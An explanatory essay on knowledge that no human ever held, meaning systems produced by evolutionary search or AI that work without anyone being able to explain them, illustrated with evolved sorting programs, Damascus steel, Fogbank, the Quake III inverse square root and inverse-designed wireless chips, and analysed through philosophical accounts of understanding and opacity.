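# Knowledge humans never had: understanding and controlling systems designed by AI

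## Lost skill and knowledge nobody ever had

Never-held knowledge is knowledge of how or why a system works that no person or group has ever had. Such a system does what its users want and can be inspected, but nobody can explain it. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made these systems more common, because it now produces circuits, software and proofs that pass every check although nobody has worked out the reasons behind them. Some researchers worry that people will come to rely on such products and then be unable to take back control of them. People could not recover the understanding they would need from a retired engineer or a misplaced manual, because nobody ever had it.

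W. Daniel Hillis, an American computer engineer, encountered an early case in the 1980s. His company, Thinking Machines, built the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 64,000 processors working at once. Hillis used it to evolve programs that sorted numbers. Every program began as a random string of instructions. The computer tested them all, deleted the poor sorters and copied the good ones with random changes, repeating this for thousands of generations. In *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, Hillis (1990) reported that the search got stuck less often when the tests evolved too, growing harder as the sorters improved. In Web of Stories' *Recreating evolution inside a computer* (2016), he said that the evolved programs sorted far more efficiently than anything he could write. He could see every line of their code, but said, "I couldn't explain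 how they worked."

A person can easily check a sorting program by giving it a jumbled list and seeing whether the list comes out in order. Passing this check shows that the program works, but not why it works.

### Search, models and agents

Hillis's method is an example of design by search, in which a person supplies a way to generate many candidate designs and a way to score them, and nobody has to explain why the winner works. Since the score depends only on results, a winning design may exploit facts that nobody on the project knows. Hillis's 2016 Long Now Foundation essay, *The Enlightenment Is Dead, Long Live the Entanglement*, describes simulated walking machines, also evolved on the Connection Machine, that exploited a rounding error, unknown to the programmers, in the computer's arithmetic unit.

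An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its parameters. Engineers write the code that multiplies and adds these numbers, but they do not choose the values, which are set by training. A computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. A large language model is a model trained this way on text. Training closely resembles design by search, although it adjusts one candidate little by little, where Hillis bred thousands. "Nobody writes these systems line by line," as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) put it in September, and every leading AI company now has a team whose job is to find out what the company's own models are doing.

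An AI agent is a model with access to tools, running in a loop. The model might output a command to run software, for example. The result goes back to the model as new input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished. In *The Industrialization of Research*, the computer scientist Emmanuel Jeannot (2026) distinguishes the older use of AI as a tool, where people frame the problem and set the limits of the method, from its use as a more or less autonomous assistant that receives an open problem and works out how to solve it. One of Jeannot's examples is a combinatorics problem that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for several weeks. The model Claude Opus 4.6 solved it in a few hours, over about thirty rounds of exploration.

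People can therefore lack an explanation of the model or of what it makes. A company might understand its AI poorly and still get a bridge design from it that any structural engineer can follow. The reverse is also possible. Hillis completely understood the simple program that bred his sorters, but not the sorters themselves.

### The argument in four premises

The worry about control can be set out as an argument with four premises.

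1. AI designs systems that no person understands.
2. People come to depend on those systems.
3. Taking back control of them would require understanding them.
4. People could not build that understanding in time, or could not build it at all.

If all four hold, people end up depending on systems that they cannot take back control of. "Control" here means being able to stop, limit, redirect, repair or replace a system. "Understanding" means being able to explain how a system works and why it has the form it has, and to predict what a change to it would do. A person may understand a system well enough for one purpose but not for another.

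Each premise can fail, with different results. If somebody does understand the systems AI designs, or could do so by reading them for an afternoon, the problem is a familiar one of documentation and staffing. If people do not depend on the systems, they can switch them off and carry on as before, and the missing explanation is only a curiosity. (People can become dependent without deciding to, by handing over one function after another, which the literature on AI calls gradual disempowerment.) If control does not require understanding, because operators can stop or replace a system they cannot explain, then never-held knowledge is a loss to science and an inconvenience to engineers, but people keep control. And if people can build the understanding when they need it, the remaining questions are who pays for the work and how early they start.

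The premises also have to be true of the same system at the same time. An inexplicable sorting program that nobody uses and a power grid that everybody uses but engineers understand do not together support the conclusion. People often make this mistake when they talk loosely about incomprehensible technology.

The last premise contains two claims, one much stronger than the other. The weaker claim is that people could not build the understanding in time. This depends on speed and money, so evidence from comparable projects bears on it. The stronger claim is that people could not build it at all, which depends on the limits of the human mind. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) draws the line between the two by separating ideas that people were unlikely to come up with but can grasp once they see them from distinctions for which people have no adequate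 concept. A model might use both kinds, but the paper treats whether trained models use the second as an open empirical question.

### Entanglement and intellectual debt

The idea that people build things they don't understand is older than current AI. In a 2016 essay, Hillis argues that people in the Enlightenment made progress by taking things apart and finding causes, and that they built machines the same way, giving each component a purpose. But when a program is designed by mutation and selection, it may be hard to tell what a particular line is for. Hillis suspects that the question is badly formed, because purposes come from the engineering process and no engineer assigned one to that line. Hillis calls the new era the Age of Entanglement.

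The complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman took up the word "Entanglement" in a book of the same year, *Overcomplicated*. A commentary on the book from NPR Illinois (2016) describes the Entanglement as an era of technologies too complex for any of us to grasp. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because a few hundred people could together know everything about a system that no one person can grasp.

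*Intellectual Debt*, by the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain (2019), came closer to the present argument. It adapted a term from software engineering, where technical debt is the later work that quick fixes create. People take on intellectual debt when they accept an answer that works and do not look for the theory behind it. Drug discovery has long worked this way, "answers first, explanations later", and Zittrain argues that machine learning extends the practice to almost every field. He worries first that without a theory people cannot tell how a system will handle unusual cases. Students at MIT altered a photograph of a cat in a way people could not see, and Google's image classifier labelled it guacamole with complete confidence. He also expects trouble where many unexplained systems interact, and he fears that a public content with answers will stop paying for explanations. He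 proposes a kind of balance sheet that records where society uses unexplained answers, so that researchers know which to explain first.

Calling missing knowledge a debt suggests that people can usually acquire it later. The Algorithmic Bridge's blog post *AI's Hidden Unpayable Intellectual Debt* denies that this applies to AI. It contrasts AI with the CrowdStrike outage, in which a faulty software update disabled 8.5 million devices. Engineers understood that software, so they found the error quickly and learned from it. The post claims that people learn next to nothing when a neural network fails. That is an overstatement, because researchers learned a good deal from the guacamole result about how image classifiers differ from human eyes. But the post is right that people learn more from a failure when they already have a theory that the failure can contradict.

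TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* (2026) reports on an article in *Science* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West of the Swiss institute EPFL. Horvitz and West point out that AI systems now help to design and refine other AI systems. They hold that partial understanding is useful, especially for catching risks early, and do not ask that people understand every parameter. They worry that people may simply lose interest in understanding these systems. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* asks whether scientists will come to treat AI results the way chess players treat engine moves, which they trust because the engine wins.

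Jeannot also uses the chess comparison, but his essay is more helpful for treating the loss of competence and the absence of comprehension under separate headings. Competence is lost when institutions train fewer young scientists because machines do the work, and the skills that pass from supervisor to student are lost with it. Comprehension is absent when an AI system produces a theory that predicts well but that no human has ever understood. Each problem makes the other worse. Working out an unexplained theory after the fact requires trained scientists, and Jeannot warns that the supply of people able to evaluate and correct AI systems may shrink just as the systems' output grows.

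### What counts as never-held

Lost knowledge is knowledge that people once had and no longer have. Never-held knowledge is knowledge that nobody has ever had. The two can look the same to a machine's operator, who has nobody to ask in either case. Both are also easy to confuse with knowledge that somebody does have. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that its holder cannot put fully into words, such as a doctoral supervisor's feel for when a result is trustworthy. Unrecorded knowledge has not been written down, such as a machinist's knowledge of which settings work, and may be lost when the machinist retires. Distributed knowledge is spread across many people. Hillis's example is Wikipedia, which is too large and changes too quickly for any contributor to read in full, though every article has people who know what is in it.

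Even when knowledge of a system's parts is distributed among several people, it can be that none of them knows how the parts interact. Zittrain retells the story of a used biology book on Amazon whose lowest price climbed past $1.7 million in 2011. One seller's software set its price each day at 99.83% of a rival's, and the rival's software set its own at 127.059% of the first seller's. Each seller presumably knew its own rule, but together the rules raised the price by about 27% every round. Nobody knew this until the biologist Michael Eisen noticed the pattern and multiplied the two percentages, which took him a few days. Until then, the explanation of the price was never-held knowledge in the strict sense.

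Old code whose programmers have left is harder to classify. Banks still run software in COBOL, a programming language from the 1960s, and a column in MSDN Magazine (2016) describes how knowledge of a program erodes once its team disperses. Somebody once knew why each routine was there, so that knowledge has been lost. The whole program is a less certain case, because decades of patches by people who never met can produce behaviour that no one was ever in a position to predict. Even a system that people wrote line by line can therefore contain behaviour that nobody ever understood. When a routine update at the Royal Bank of Scotland went wrong in 2012, staff needed days to reconstruct what had happened, while millions of customers could not use their accounts.

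A drug with an unknown mechanism easily fits the definition. The package insert for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, has stated that its mechanism is unknown. Chemists know the molecule's exact structure, but nobody has been able to explain why it works in the body. Doctors still control its use well enough by choosing the dose and stopping treatment when needed, which suggests that some kinds of control need little understanding. This is less reassuring when unexplained things combine, because twenty drugs make 190 possible pairs and over a million possible combinations, too many for any trial programme to cover.

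Crop breeding is design by search, done in a field instead of on a computer. The breeder crosses plants, grows the offspring, keeps the best and repeats. Short-stemmed wheat varieties spread through Mexico and South Asia in the 1960s and fed hundreds of millions of people, but plant scientists did not isolate the genes that shorten the stem, or work out how they act, until 1999. Until then, the world depended on a design whose mechanism no one could explain, so this too meets the definition of never-held knowledge.

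The definition therefore covers many cases that have nothing to do with AI, and it would be a mistake to treat every case as dangerous. The wheat was harmless to human control because farmers could go back to older varieties, and breeders who wanted a different plant could run the same search again. People may or may not have the same options with an AI-designed system they depend on, so each system has to be assessed separately.

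### Whether it is harder to obtain than lost knowledge

Much of the argument's force comes from the idea that knowledge nobody ever had must be harder to get than lost skills, which societies have recovered before. There is a good reason to believe this. A lost skill once fitted into a working life and an apprentice could learn it, so a human mind can hold it. A lost human design also had a rationale, so an investigator who asks what some part was for can expect an answer to exist. A design produced by a search may have no rationale, and a human mind may be unable to hold it. Hillis says evolved programs may not be understandable at all, in the sense that nobody could tell a story of causes and effects about them.

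The history of Damascus steel, a favourite example of a lost art, weakens the first half of this reason. *The Key Role of Impurities in Ancient Damascus Steel Blades* (Verhoeven, Pendray and Dauksch, 1998) examines the patterned blades that smiths forged from Indian steel until about 1750. The pattern comes from bands of tiny iron carbide particles, which form only if the steel contains traces of certain elements, chiefly vanadium, of which forty parts per million are enough. A smith could teach an apprentice how to heat and forge the brittle ingots and how to grind away the surface layer that hid the pattern. No smith could have taught the need for vanadium, because ingots with and without it look exactly the same. The paper suggests that the original ore ran out, the old method stopped working, and the smiths who knew it died without passing it on because it seemed useless.

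The smiths who made Damascus steel had a recipe that worked under conditions nobody had identified. Nobody had known the explanation until modern researchers found it by experiment, partly by luck, because one of their raw materials happened to contain vanadium. *Rethinking Damascus Steel* (2007), however, argues that the technology was never lost and that many Western smiths and metallurgists merely failed to understand the mechanism. If that is correct, the steel is a poor example of lost skill but an even better example of a craft practised for centuries without anyone knowing why it worked.

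Something similar happened with Fogbank, the code name of a classified material in American nuclear warheads. The government closed the plant that made it after finishing the last W76 warhead in 1989, and decided in 2000 that it needed more. By then most of the staff had gone. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, the National Nuclear Security Administration rebuilt the process from historical records and obtained a purer material than before. But the warhead needed the old impurity, so the agency had to revise the process to put it back, and certified production only in 2008. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons*, a 2009 report by the auditors of the US Congress, puts the spending on these production problems at $69 million and the delay to the first refurbished warhead at a year. The agency described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the original in answers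 published by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The first makers may never have known that the impurity mattered, since one would expect the records to say so if they had.

Both recoveries were slow because evidence was scarce, which is not a problem with most AI designs. Fogbank's plant was gone and its makers had kept few records. Owners of museum-quality blades rarely let anyone cut them up, and Verhoeven and colleagues relied partly on pieces of four swords that a collector had given to science before 1924. An evolved program, by contrast, is usually intact. Investigators can copy it for free, run it a million times, and delete a line to see what breaks.

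People can have a complete record of a system and still be unable to explain how it works. Biologists have mapped all of the few hundred nerve cells in the roundworm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, but Hillis said in 2016 that they still could not explain how this nervous system worked. The comparison with software is somewhat limited because a program is easier to experiment on than a worm. Pierucci and colleagues describe a state of partial understanding of AI models, in which researchers can locate an internal pattern, switch it on and off and measure the effects without being able to say what it means. That level of understanding would be enough for some kinds of repair.

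These cases show that lost knowledge can be harder to obtain than knowledge nobody ever had. Explaining the Amazon price took days, while the steel puzzled metallurgists for two centuries. This is partly because people lack different things in the two situations. People who lose a skill can no longer make something. Anyone can copy an unexplained program, but its users cannot change it on purpose and predict the result. The original reason for expecting never-held knowledge to be harder to obtain still applies to that task, because a design produced by search may have no rationale to find, unlike a design that people reasoned out.

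The AI cases look worse than earlier ones because AI systems keep changing. Aspirin stayed the same molecule from its synthesis in 1897 until 1995, the year to which Zittrain dates its explanation, so chemists could return to it whenever their methods improved. (John Vane had found the central step, the blocking of prostaglandin production, in 1971.) Horvitz and West, in a passage TechRadar quotes, write of "recursive cycles that can outpace human understanding". If an investigator needs five years to explain a system that its operators replace every six months, the system will be out of use by the time the explanation is ready.

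## What it means to understand a designed system

Whether somebody's understanding of a system is adequate depends on who they are, what they are trying to understand and what they need it for, as Zhu, Lu and Ding argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026). A driver, for example, needs to know far less about a car than the mechanic who repairs it. It is therefore more useful to divide understanding into abilities and test each one than to ask whether somebody understands a system.

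### Six levels of understanding

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Operate | Can the person get the system to do its job? |
| Predict | Can they say beforehand what it will do in a case they have not tried? |
| Diagnose | Can they find the cause when it goes wrong? |
| Modify safely | Can they change it and say beforehand what else the change will affect? |
| Explain the design rationale | Can they say why it has this form and not another? |
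| Design a replacement | Can they build a different system that does the same job? |

People often have one of these abilities without the next. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) describes a program of about 200,000 lines that monitored factories. The programmers at each site had its documentation and full guidance from the producer, and they could operate it, but they regularly ran into problems they could not diagnose or resolve. The producer's own fault-finders, who had worked on the program since its design, resolved these problems easily.

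Reaching a higher level of understanding doesn't always require the lower ones. Someone may be able to design a replacement for a machine without knowing how the old one worked, because knowing what it was for is enough.

Testing matters because people are poor judges of their own understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports the psychologist Frank Keil's finding that people often think they know how a helicopter gets its lift, or how pedalling moves a bicycle, and are badly wrong. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that people can have the feeling of understanding without actually understanding, or the reverse.

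### The fast inverse square root

A short piece of code from the 3D game Quake III, which calculates the inverse square root of a number (1/√x), illustrates all six levels. Games need this calculation constantly, for example to rescale an arrow to length one before calculating how light falls on a surface. In *Fast Inverse Square Root* (2003), the mathematician Chris Lomont timed the routine at about four times the speed of the ordinary calculation. The code contains the number 0x5f3759df (the prefix 0x marks a number in base 16), and no comment explains why. The programmer's only comment on that line was a baffled swear word, according to a Rose-Hulman course page also called *Fast Inverse Square Root*.

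The routine exploits the way computers store numbers. A positive number takes up 32 bits, which hold an exponent E and a fraction M between 0 and 1, and its value is

x = (1 + M) × 2^(E − 127).

The routine treats the same bits as a whole number, which comes to 2^23 × (E + M). Since the base-2 logarithm of 1 + M is close to M, this whole number is roughly the logarithm of x, stretched and shifted. Taking an inverse square root means multiplying the logarithm by −½. The routine therefore halves the whole number, by moving its bits one place to the right, and subtracts the result from the constant:

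new bits = 0x5f3759df − (old bits ÷ 2).

The new bits, converted back to an ordinary number, are a first guess at 1/√x. A Northeastern University note, *Fast Inverse SquareRoot*, derives the formula for the constant as 3/2 × 2^23 × (127 − σ), where σ corrects for the gap between M and the true logarithm. Without that correction, the constant would be 0x5f400000 and the first guess could be off by almost 9%. The constant in the code corresponds to a σ of about 0.045.

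The routine then improves the guess, y, with one step of Newton's method, a standard way of refining an approximate answer. The step replaces y with ½y(3 − xy²). For x = 16, the right answer is 0.25. The first guess is 0.2416, and the Newton step brings it to 0.2496.

A programmer can use the routine without knowing any of this, and Lomont found copies of it in several other graphics libraries. Anyone who has seen the error figures can predict its output for ordinary numbers to within 0.18%. Predicting the output for unusual inputs takes more knowledge. The inverse square root of zero is infinite, but the routine returns about 2 × 10^19, which someone can work out by following its steps.

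Diagnosing a fault takes a different kind of knowledge. The Quake III code stores the bits in a data type called "long", which was 32 bits wide on the PCs of the time but is 64 bits wide on most Linux machines today. When compiled on one of those machines, the old code reads four bytes too many and can return nonsense. A programmer who has only the error figures will notice that the answers are wrong, but to find the cause they need to know that the method depends on reading exactly 32 bits.

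Lomont's attempt to improve the constant shows how a modification can go wrong even for someone who understands nearly everything. He worked out formulas for the error of the first guess and calculated which constant would minimize the worst error. He then tested it on every number the format can hold.

| Constant | Worst error of first guess | Worst error after one Newton step |
|---|---|---|
| 0x5f3759df (original) | 3.43756% | 0.175228% |
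| 0x5f37642f (derived by Lomont) | 3.42128% | 0.177585% |
| 0x5f375a86 (found by search) | 3.43652% | 0.175124% |

The constant Lomont derived improved the first guess as he had predicted, but it made the final answer worse. He then had a computer try the constants on either side of the original, and it found one slightly better than both the original and the one he had derived. He left open why the best first guess does not lead to the best final answer.

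Some algebra explains it. If the first guess is too high by a fraction e, the Newton step gives a result that is too low by 3/2 e² + ½ e³. If the guess is too low by the same fraction, the result is too low by 3/2 e² − ½ e³. A high guess therefore leaves a larger error than an equally low one. Lomont's derived constant made the worst high guess and the worst low guess equally bad. The original constant makes the worst high guess slightly better and the worst low guess slightly worse, and it differs from the constant Lomont found by search by only 167 units in the last place.

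This suggests that whoever chose 0x5f3759df judged it by the final answer. They could have found it with algebra or by trial and error, and the number would look the same either way. Lomont did not know who the author was and wanted to find out whether the method was "derived or just guessed and tested". People can now justify the constant without knowing how its author arrived at it. Someone who wants to change the routine will find the justification more useful than that history. A design that an AI finds by search may have no history of reasons, but people may still be able to justify it.

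Replacing the routine is easier than explaining it. Algorithmica's *Fast Inverse Square Root* notes that x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, have an instruction that does the same job with an error of at most about 0.037%. A programmer can switch to it without learning what the constant was for, as long as nothing else in the program relies on the old routine's particular errors.

### Two philosophical accounts

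Most of the six tests require a person to say what would happen if something were different. In 2003 the philosopher James Woodward argued that a good explanation lets people answer such questions. Stephen Grimm developed the idea into an account of the mental state of understanding. As the Stanford Encyclopedia describes it, a person who understands a system has something like a map of which parts depend on which, and can anticipate whether and how a change in one part will change the others. Accepting that the connections exist is not enough, because somebody might learn from an expert that the constant affects the routine's accuracy and still have no idea what a larger constant would do.

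*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* agrees that people understand more when they can make precise predictions across a wider range of circumstances. But it objects that a person might predict well without being able to put the knowledge into words, and that scientific understanding also requires an explanation others can follow. Grimm accepts that people can understand some things without being able to articulate them. The objection is important for a system that many people depend on, because an operator who cannot say what they know cannot easily pass it on to a successor.

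Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa object that the abilities Grimm describes are not unique to understanding, since even knowing that a traffic light is red involves being ready to change one's mind when it turns green. They may be right, but the tests work equally well if understanding is a kind of knowledge, as Grimm himself argued in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?* (2006).

De Regt's account also requires a theory. According to de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, people understand a phenomenon when they can use a theory that is intelligible to them to predict how it will behave. A theory is intelligible to people if it has qualities they value because these make it easier to build models with. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, one of de Regt's criteria is that scientists find a theory intelligible if they can recognise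 its characteristic qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations. The theory of the fast inverse square root meets this criterion for many programmers, who can see without calculating that multiplying the input by four will exactly halve the output, because the exponent goes up by two and the routine subtracts half the exponent.

The review raises the worry that this makes too much depend on context, since a theory intelligible to scientists with one set of skills may be unintelligible to others. For engineers, a bigger difficulty is that de Regt does not require the theory to be true. Before Lomont, David Eberly had explained the first guess as a single straight-line approximation. Lomont found this explanation illuminating but incorrect, because the guess follows several straight pieces with different slopes. An engineer could use Eberly's explanation to see roughly why the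 routine works, but would have optimised the wrong curve if they used it to choose a better constant.

### Opacity

A system is opaque when a person cannot follow its steps or see how they bear on the outcome. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) gives the best-known definition. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at time t if X does not know all of its epistemically relevant elements at t, roughly the steps that matter for justifying its result. It is *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Learning more can end ordinary opacity but not essential opacity. The weaker and stronger claims in the argument's fourth premise differ in the same way.

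Humphreys argued that most computer simulations are essentially opaque because they involve too many steps, carried out too fast. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, replies that it is unclear which elements of a simulation are relevant. If the elements are large, such as the state of a simulated climate at the end of each year, a scientist can know them all. If they are as small as single additions, nobody could know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had tried to repair the definition by calling a process opaque when people cannot check every step of its justification. Beisbart finds this too narrow and proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why it produces its results.

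Lomont's tests support Beisbart. He ran each constant on some two billion positive numbers, too many calculations for anyone to check by hand, so the tests were opaque by Durán and Formanek's definition. But his formulas had predicted a maximum error of 3.43758% in the original constant's first guess, and the computer found 3.43756%, so the result was not mysterious. A short theory can make a very long calculation understandable. Some researchers therefore measure how comprehensible a system is by how far people can compress its description. An AI model with billions of parameters would be beyond understanding if no shorter account of them existed that a person could use, but not merely because nobody can read them all.

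### Naur's theory of a program

Naur, a Danish computer scientist, thought that programmers chiefly produce a theory, and that the program's text is a by-product. He used "theory" in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, to mean knowledge that enables a person to do something and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how each part relates to the outside world and why it is as it is, and can respond well to requests for changes.

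Naur argued that documents cannot fully convey this theory, and gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions. Group A had written a compiler that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language, and received the full annotated code, long written discussions of the design and personal advice. Yet in several major cases group B proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in its documentation. Group B understood the compiler well enough to propose additions that would have worked, but these would have destroyed the design's simplicity. Members of group A saw the problem at once and proposed simple solutions within the existing structure.

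Naur says a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The program may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice that it is dead only when they need to change it. Naur held that reviving a program from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". He reasoned that changing a program well means seeing how a new demand resembles what the program already does, and that people recognise such resemblances the way they recognise faces, without rules that anyone could write down. He advised a new team to throw away the old program text and solve the problem again.

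The claim of impossibility is too strong. Naur himself added that revival is costly and may produce a different theory from the original. This fits the fast inverse square root, where Lomont built a good theory from the code and a flawed explanation he found online, without knowing what the author had been thinking. But the routine is a few lines long, and the mathematical problem it solves never changes. Naur was writing about large programs that have to keep up with a changing business, and the compiler story is better evidence for those.

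### When the builder is an AI

If an AI writes a program, it is unclear who has the theory of it, in Naur's sense. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) takes Naur's position to imply that a coding agent cannot acquire the theory, so the programmer who uses the agent has to build and retain it. If the programmer does not, nobody has it. In Naur's terms, such a program would be dead from the day it was finished, even if it ran perfectly. The growing amount of code in this condition is called comprehension debt.

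The same paper disagrees with Naur about documents and holds that well-written prose can convey a program's theory very effectively. If so, an agent could write down its reasons as it worked. People could also question the agent, as group B questioned group A. But an explanation that sounds right may have little to do with how the program works, as Eberly's honest mistake shows. People would have to test the explanation by using it to predict the effects of changes to the program and then making those changes.

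In *Knowledge as Code*, Monperrus (2026) locates the knowledge in the program itself. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper in treating knowledge as something that can exist without anyone who knows it, and argues that code is the first medium to hold knowledge in a form that a machine can check. Code can also contain facts that nobody had written down before. One of his examples is ATLAS, a linear algebra library. When somebody installs ATLAS, it times many versions of each operation on that computer and builds the library from the fastest. Monperrus calls this learning by execution. In 29,260 records of coding agents at work, he found that a quarter of the lines of code the agents wrote were probes, which they ran to find something out.

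A person who inherits such code can rerun the checks, which helps with operating it and noticing faults. The checks are less useful for the other levels of understanding. The timings show which version is fastest on a given computer but not why, so they do not help predict which would be fastest on a computer with a different memory design. ATLAS users do not need to know, because they can run the search again on the new computer. Not knowing why matters more when a search takes months, or when its result has to work in conditions nobody can test beforehand.

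### One person or a group

No single person understands all of an airliner or a large operating system, so it would be unreasonable to require one person to understand all of an AI-designed system. The philosopher John Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) discusses a physics paper with 99 authors on short-lived "charmed" particles. About fifty physicists spent some fifty person-years collecting the data. Five groups then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 charm events, of which 37 passed all the team's checks and went into the result. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. Because they were experimentalists, none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require.

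Hardwig sees two ways to describe such cases. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, as long as they know that somebody else does, or only the community knows it. He leaves the choice to the reader. On both views, he says, a chain of trust must end with somebody who has the evidence.

A design that nobody understands meets this condition only in part. Other people can reasonably take its testers' word that it works, because the testers have evidence, but there is no one they can rely on to know why it works.

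Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, consider the objection that science has always depended on trust, so relying on an AI with a good record is nothing new. They answer that colleagues can question a human expert and hold them to account, because the understanding is still somewhere in the community. In their view, reliability may be enough for knowledge but not for understanding. In terms of the levels, a good record justifies operating a system in familiar conditions, but repairing it requires knowing how it works.

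Understanding also seems harder to pass on than knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia contrasts telling somebody when the next train arrives, which gives them the knowledge immediately, with explaining diabetes to students, who may hear the whole explanation and not grasp it. Some philosophers reply that explanations do pass on understanding when the listener has the right background. If so, an organisation that wants to understand an AI's explanations will still have to keep people with that background.

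Hiller and Randall (2022), in *Epistemic Structure in Non-Summative Social Knowledge*, argue that a group can know something that none of its members knows, if the group's structure for handling knowledge works properly. If understanding worked the same way, a company might count as understanding its software even if nobody in it did. Heidari and Mohseni reject this, citing the philosopher Kenneth Boyd's point that group understanding becomes empty if no member has to grasp anything. They require that people grasp the parts and that the community can check the whole. The two Amazon sellers with the runaway book price would fail the second requirement, because nobody had considered their pricing rules together.

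Zhu and colleagues define a group as having collective understanding when its members understand different parts, can find and combine the expertise they need, can examine disagreements, and can maintain all this as people leave and the evidence changes. An organisation could test for this by asking the group to find a fault that spans two members' parts. If each can explain their own part but they cannot find the fault together, the group cannot yet combine what its members understand.

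Heidari and Mohseni distinguish three dimensions of understanding. Comprehension is people's ability to explain a result, including its assumptions, methods and limits. Critical assessment is the ability to challenge a result and reject it if necessary. Capability retention is the community's ability to keep using the skills it needs without depending wholly on a particular AI system. They think people can often still comprehend what an AI produces, but that heavy reliance on AI more easily weakens the other two.

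The six levels leave out capability retention, because a test of what people can do today doesn't show what their successors will be able to do. Group B's compiler later passed to other programmers in the same organisation, who had no guidance from group A. About ten years later, a member of group A learned that the original structure was still visible in the code, but that the many unrelated additions around it had made it useless.

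## Circuits and instruments designed by search

Hardware is a good test of the argument's first premise, that AI designs systems no person understands. Engineers can measure what a circuit does, and physicists have known the equations for its electric and magnetic fields since the 1860s. So if the people who made a circuit still don't understand it, they can say fairly precisely what they don't know.

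### Inverse design

To design a wireless chip, engineers usually choose an arrangement of standard elements and then tune it by trying many settings, running an optimisation program or relying on experience, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*. In Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication* (2025), the electrical engineer Kaushik Sengupta calls such chips "fundamentally handcrafted". In inverse design, an engineer instead states what the device should do, and a computer searches for a layout that does it.

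Emir Ali Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology Madras used inverse design to create wireless components: antennas, resonators, filters (which let only some frequencies through) and power splitters (which divide a signal between several outputs). They published the work in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. *Generated Chip Designs Work in Mysterious Ways* describes the procedure.

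1. The engineers state the behaviour they want. For most components, this means the scattering parameters, which give the share of a signal entering at one connection that comes back out of it, and the share that comes out of each of the others, at every frequency of interest.
2. They train a fast predictor. They represent a layout as a grid of pixels, each in one of two states. The grids run from 10 by 10 pixels, for a chip 200 micrometres across, to 25 by 25, for one of 500 micrometres. Ordinary simulation software calculates how many such layouts behave, and the engineers train a neural network on the results, with a separate network for each size.
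3. A computer searches. It generates 4,000 random layouts, and the network predicts how each would behave. The program picks the layouts that come closest to the target, changes them at random to make a new pool of 4,000, and repeats.
4. The engineers build some of the winners and measure them.

The search took about six minutes for a chip 300 micrometres across, where traditional methods would have taken 21 days. A 25 by 25 grid has 2^625 possible layouts, or about 10^188. The search covers only a tiny fraction of them, so nobody can know whether the design it finds is the best one.

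The team fabricated a handful of the designs, and their measured performance was close to the networks' predictions. But according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, many of the designs the search produced did not work, and Sengupta said that human designers still had to correct some of them.

Other groups have since used the same method. Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026), in *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, applied it to the Doherty amplifier, which saves power by bringing in a second amplifier only when the signal is strong. They specified how the metal network that combines the two amplifiers' outputs should behave at its connections, then used a neural network and an evolutionary search to choose the pattern of pixels inside it. They built and measured two prototypes. Engineers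 understand the rest of the amplifier, including why the combining network has to behave this way, but they have no explanation for the pattern of pixels.

### What is missing from the Princeton chips

In the press release *AI Slashes Cost And Time For Chip Design* (Wireless Design Online, 2025), Sengupta said of the new layouts, "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." Taken literally, the claim that humans cannot understand them is too strong, because engineers can do most of the things on the six-level scale.

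Engineers can operate the chips. They can also predict how a chip will behave, because a simulator can calculate any layout's response at any frequency, including those nobody specified. If a finished chip doesn't work as expected, they can simulate a suspected defect and compare the result with the measurement. They can test a pixel change in the simulator before changing the chip. They can also replace the chip by running the search again or returning to a handcrafted design, although the handcrafted one may perform worse.

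They lack the design rationale. In a handcrafted filter, an engineer can explain that the length of a metal strip sets its resonant frequency. In a pixelated filter, the signal scatters off the whole pattern and the output is the sum of all the scattered waves, so no single pixel sets the frequency. The only explanation for a particular pixel may be that the score drops without it, which is close to what Hillis concluded about the lines of his evolved programs.

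This makes the pixelated filter harder to adjust. Suppose an engineer wants to raise a filter's frequency by 5%. With the handcrafted filter, they would know to shorten the strip. With the pixelated one, they can simulate any given change but don't know which change to make, so they have to search again. The layout is unintelligible to them by de Regt's criterion, because they cannot predict even roughly how it will behave without doing the full calculation.

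Sengupta attributes the difficulty to the number of possible layouts, which exceeds the number of atoms in the universe. That is why people could not have found the design by trying every layout, but anyone who wants to understand it has only one layout to study. The layout's size doesn't make it hard to explain either, since even the largest grid consists of 625 yes-or-no choices, which fit in less than 80 bytes.

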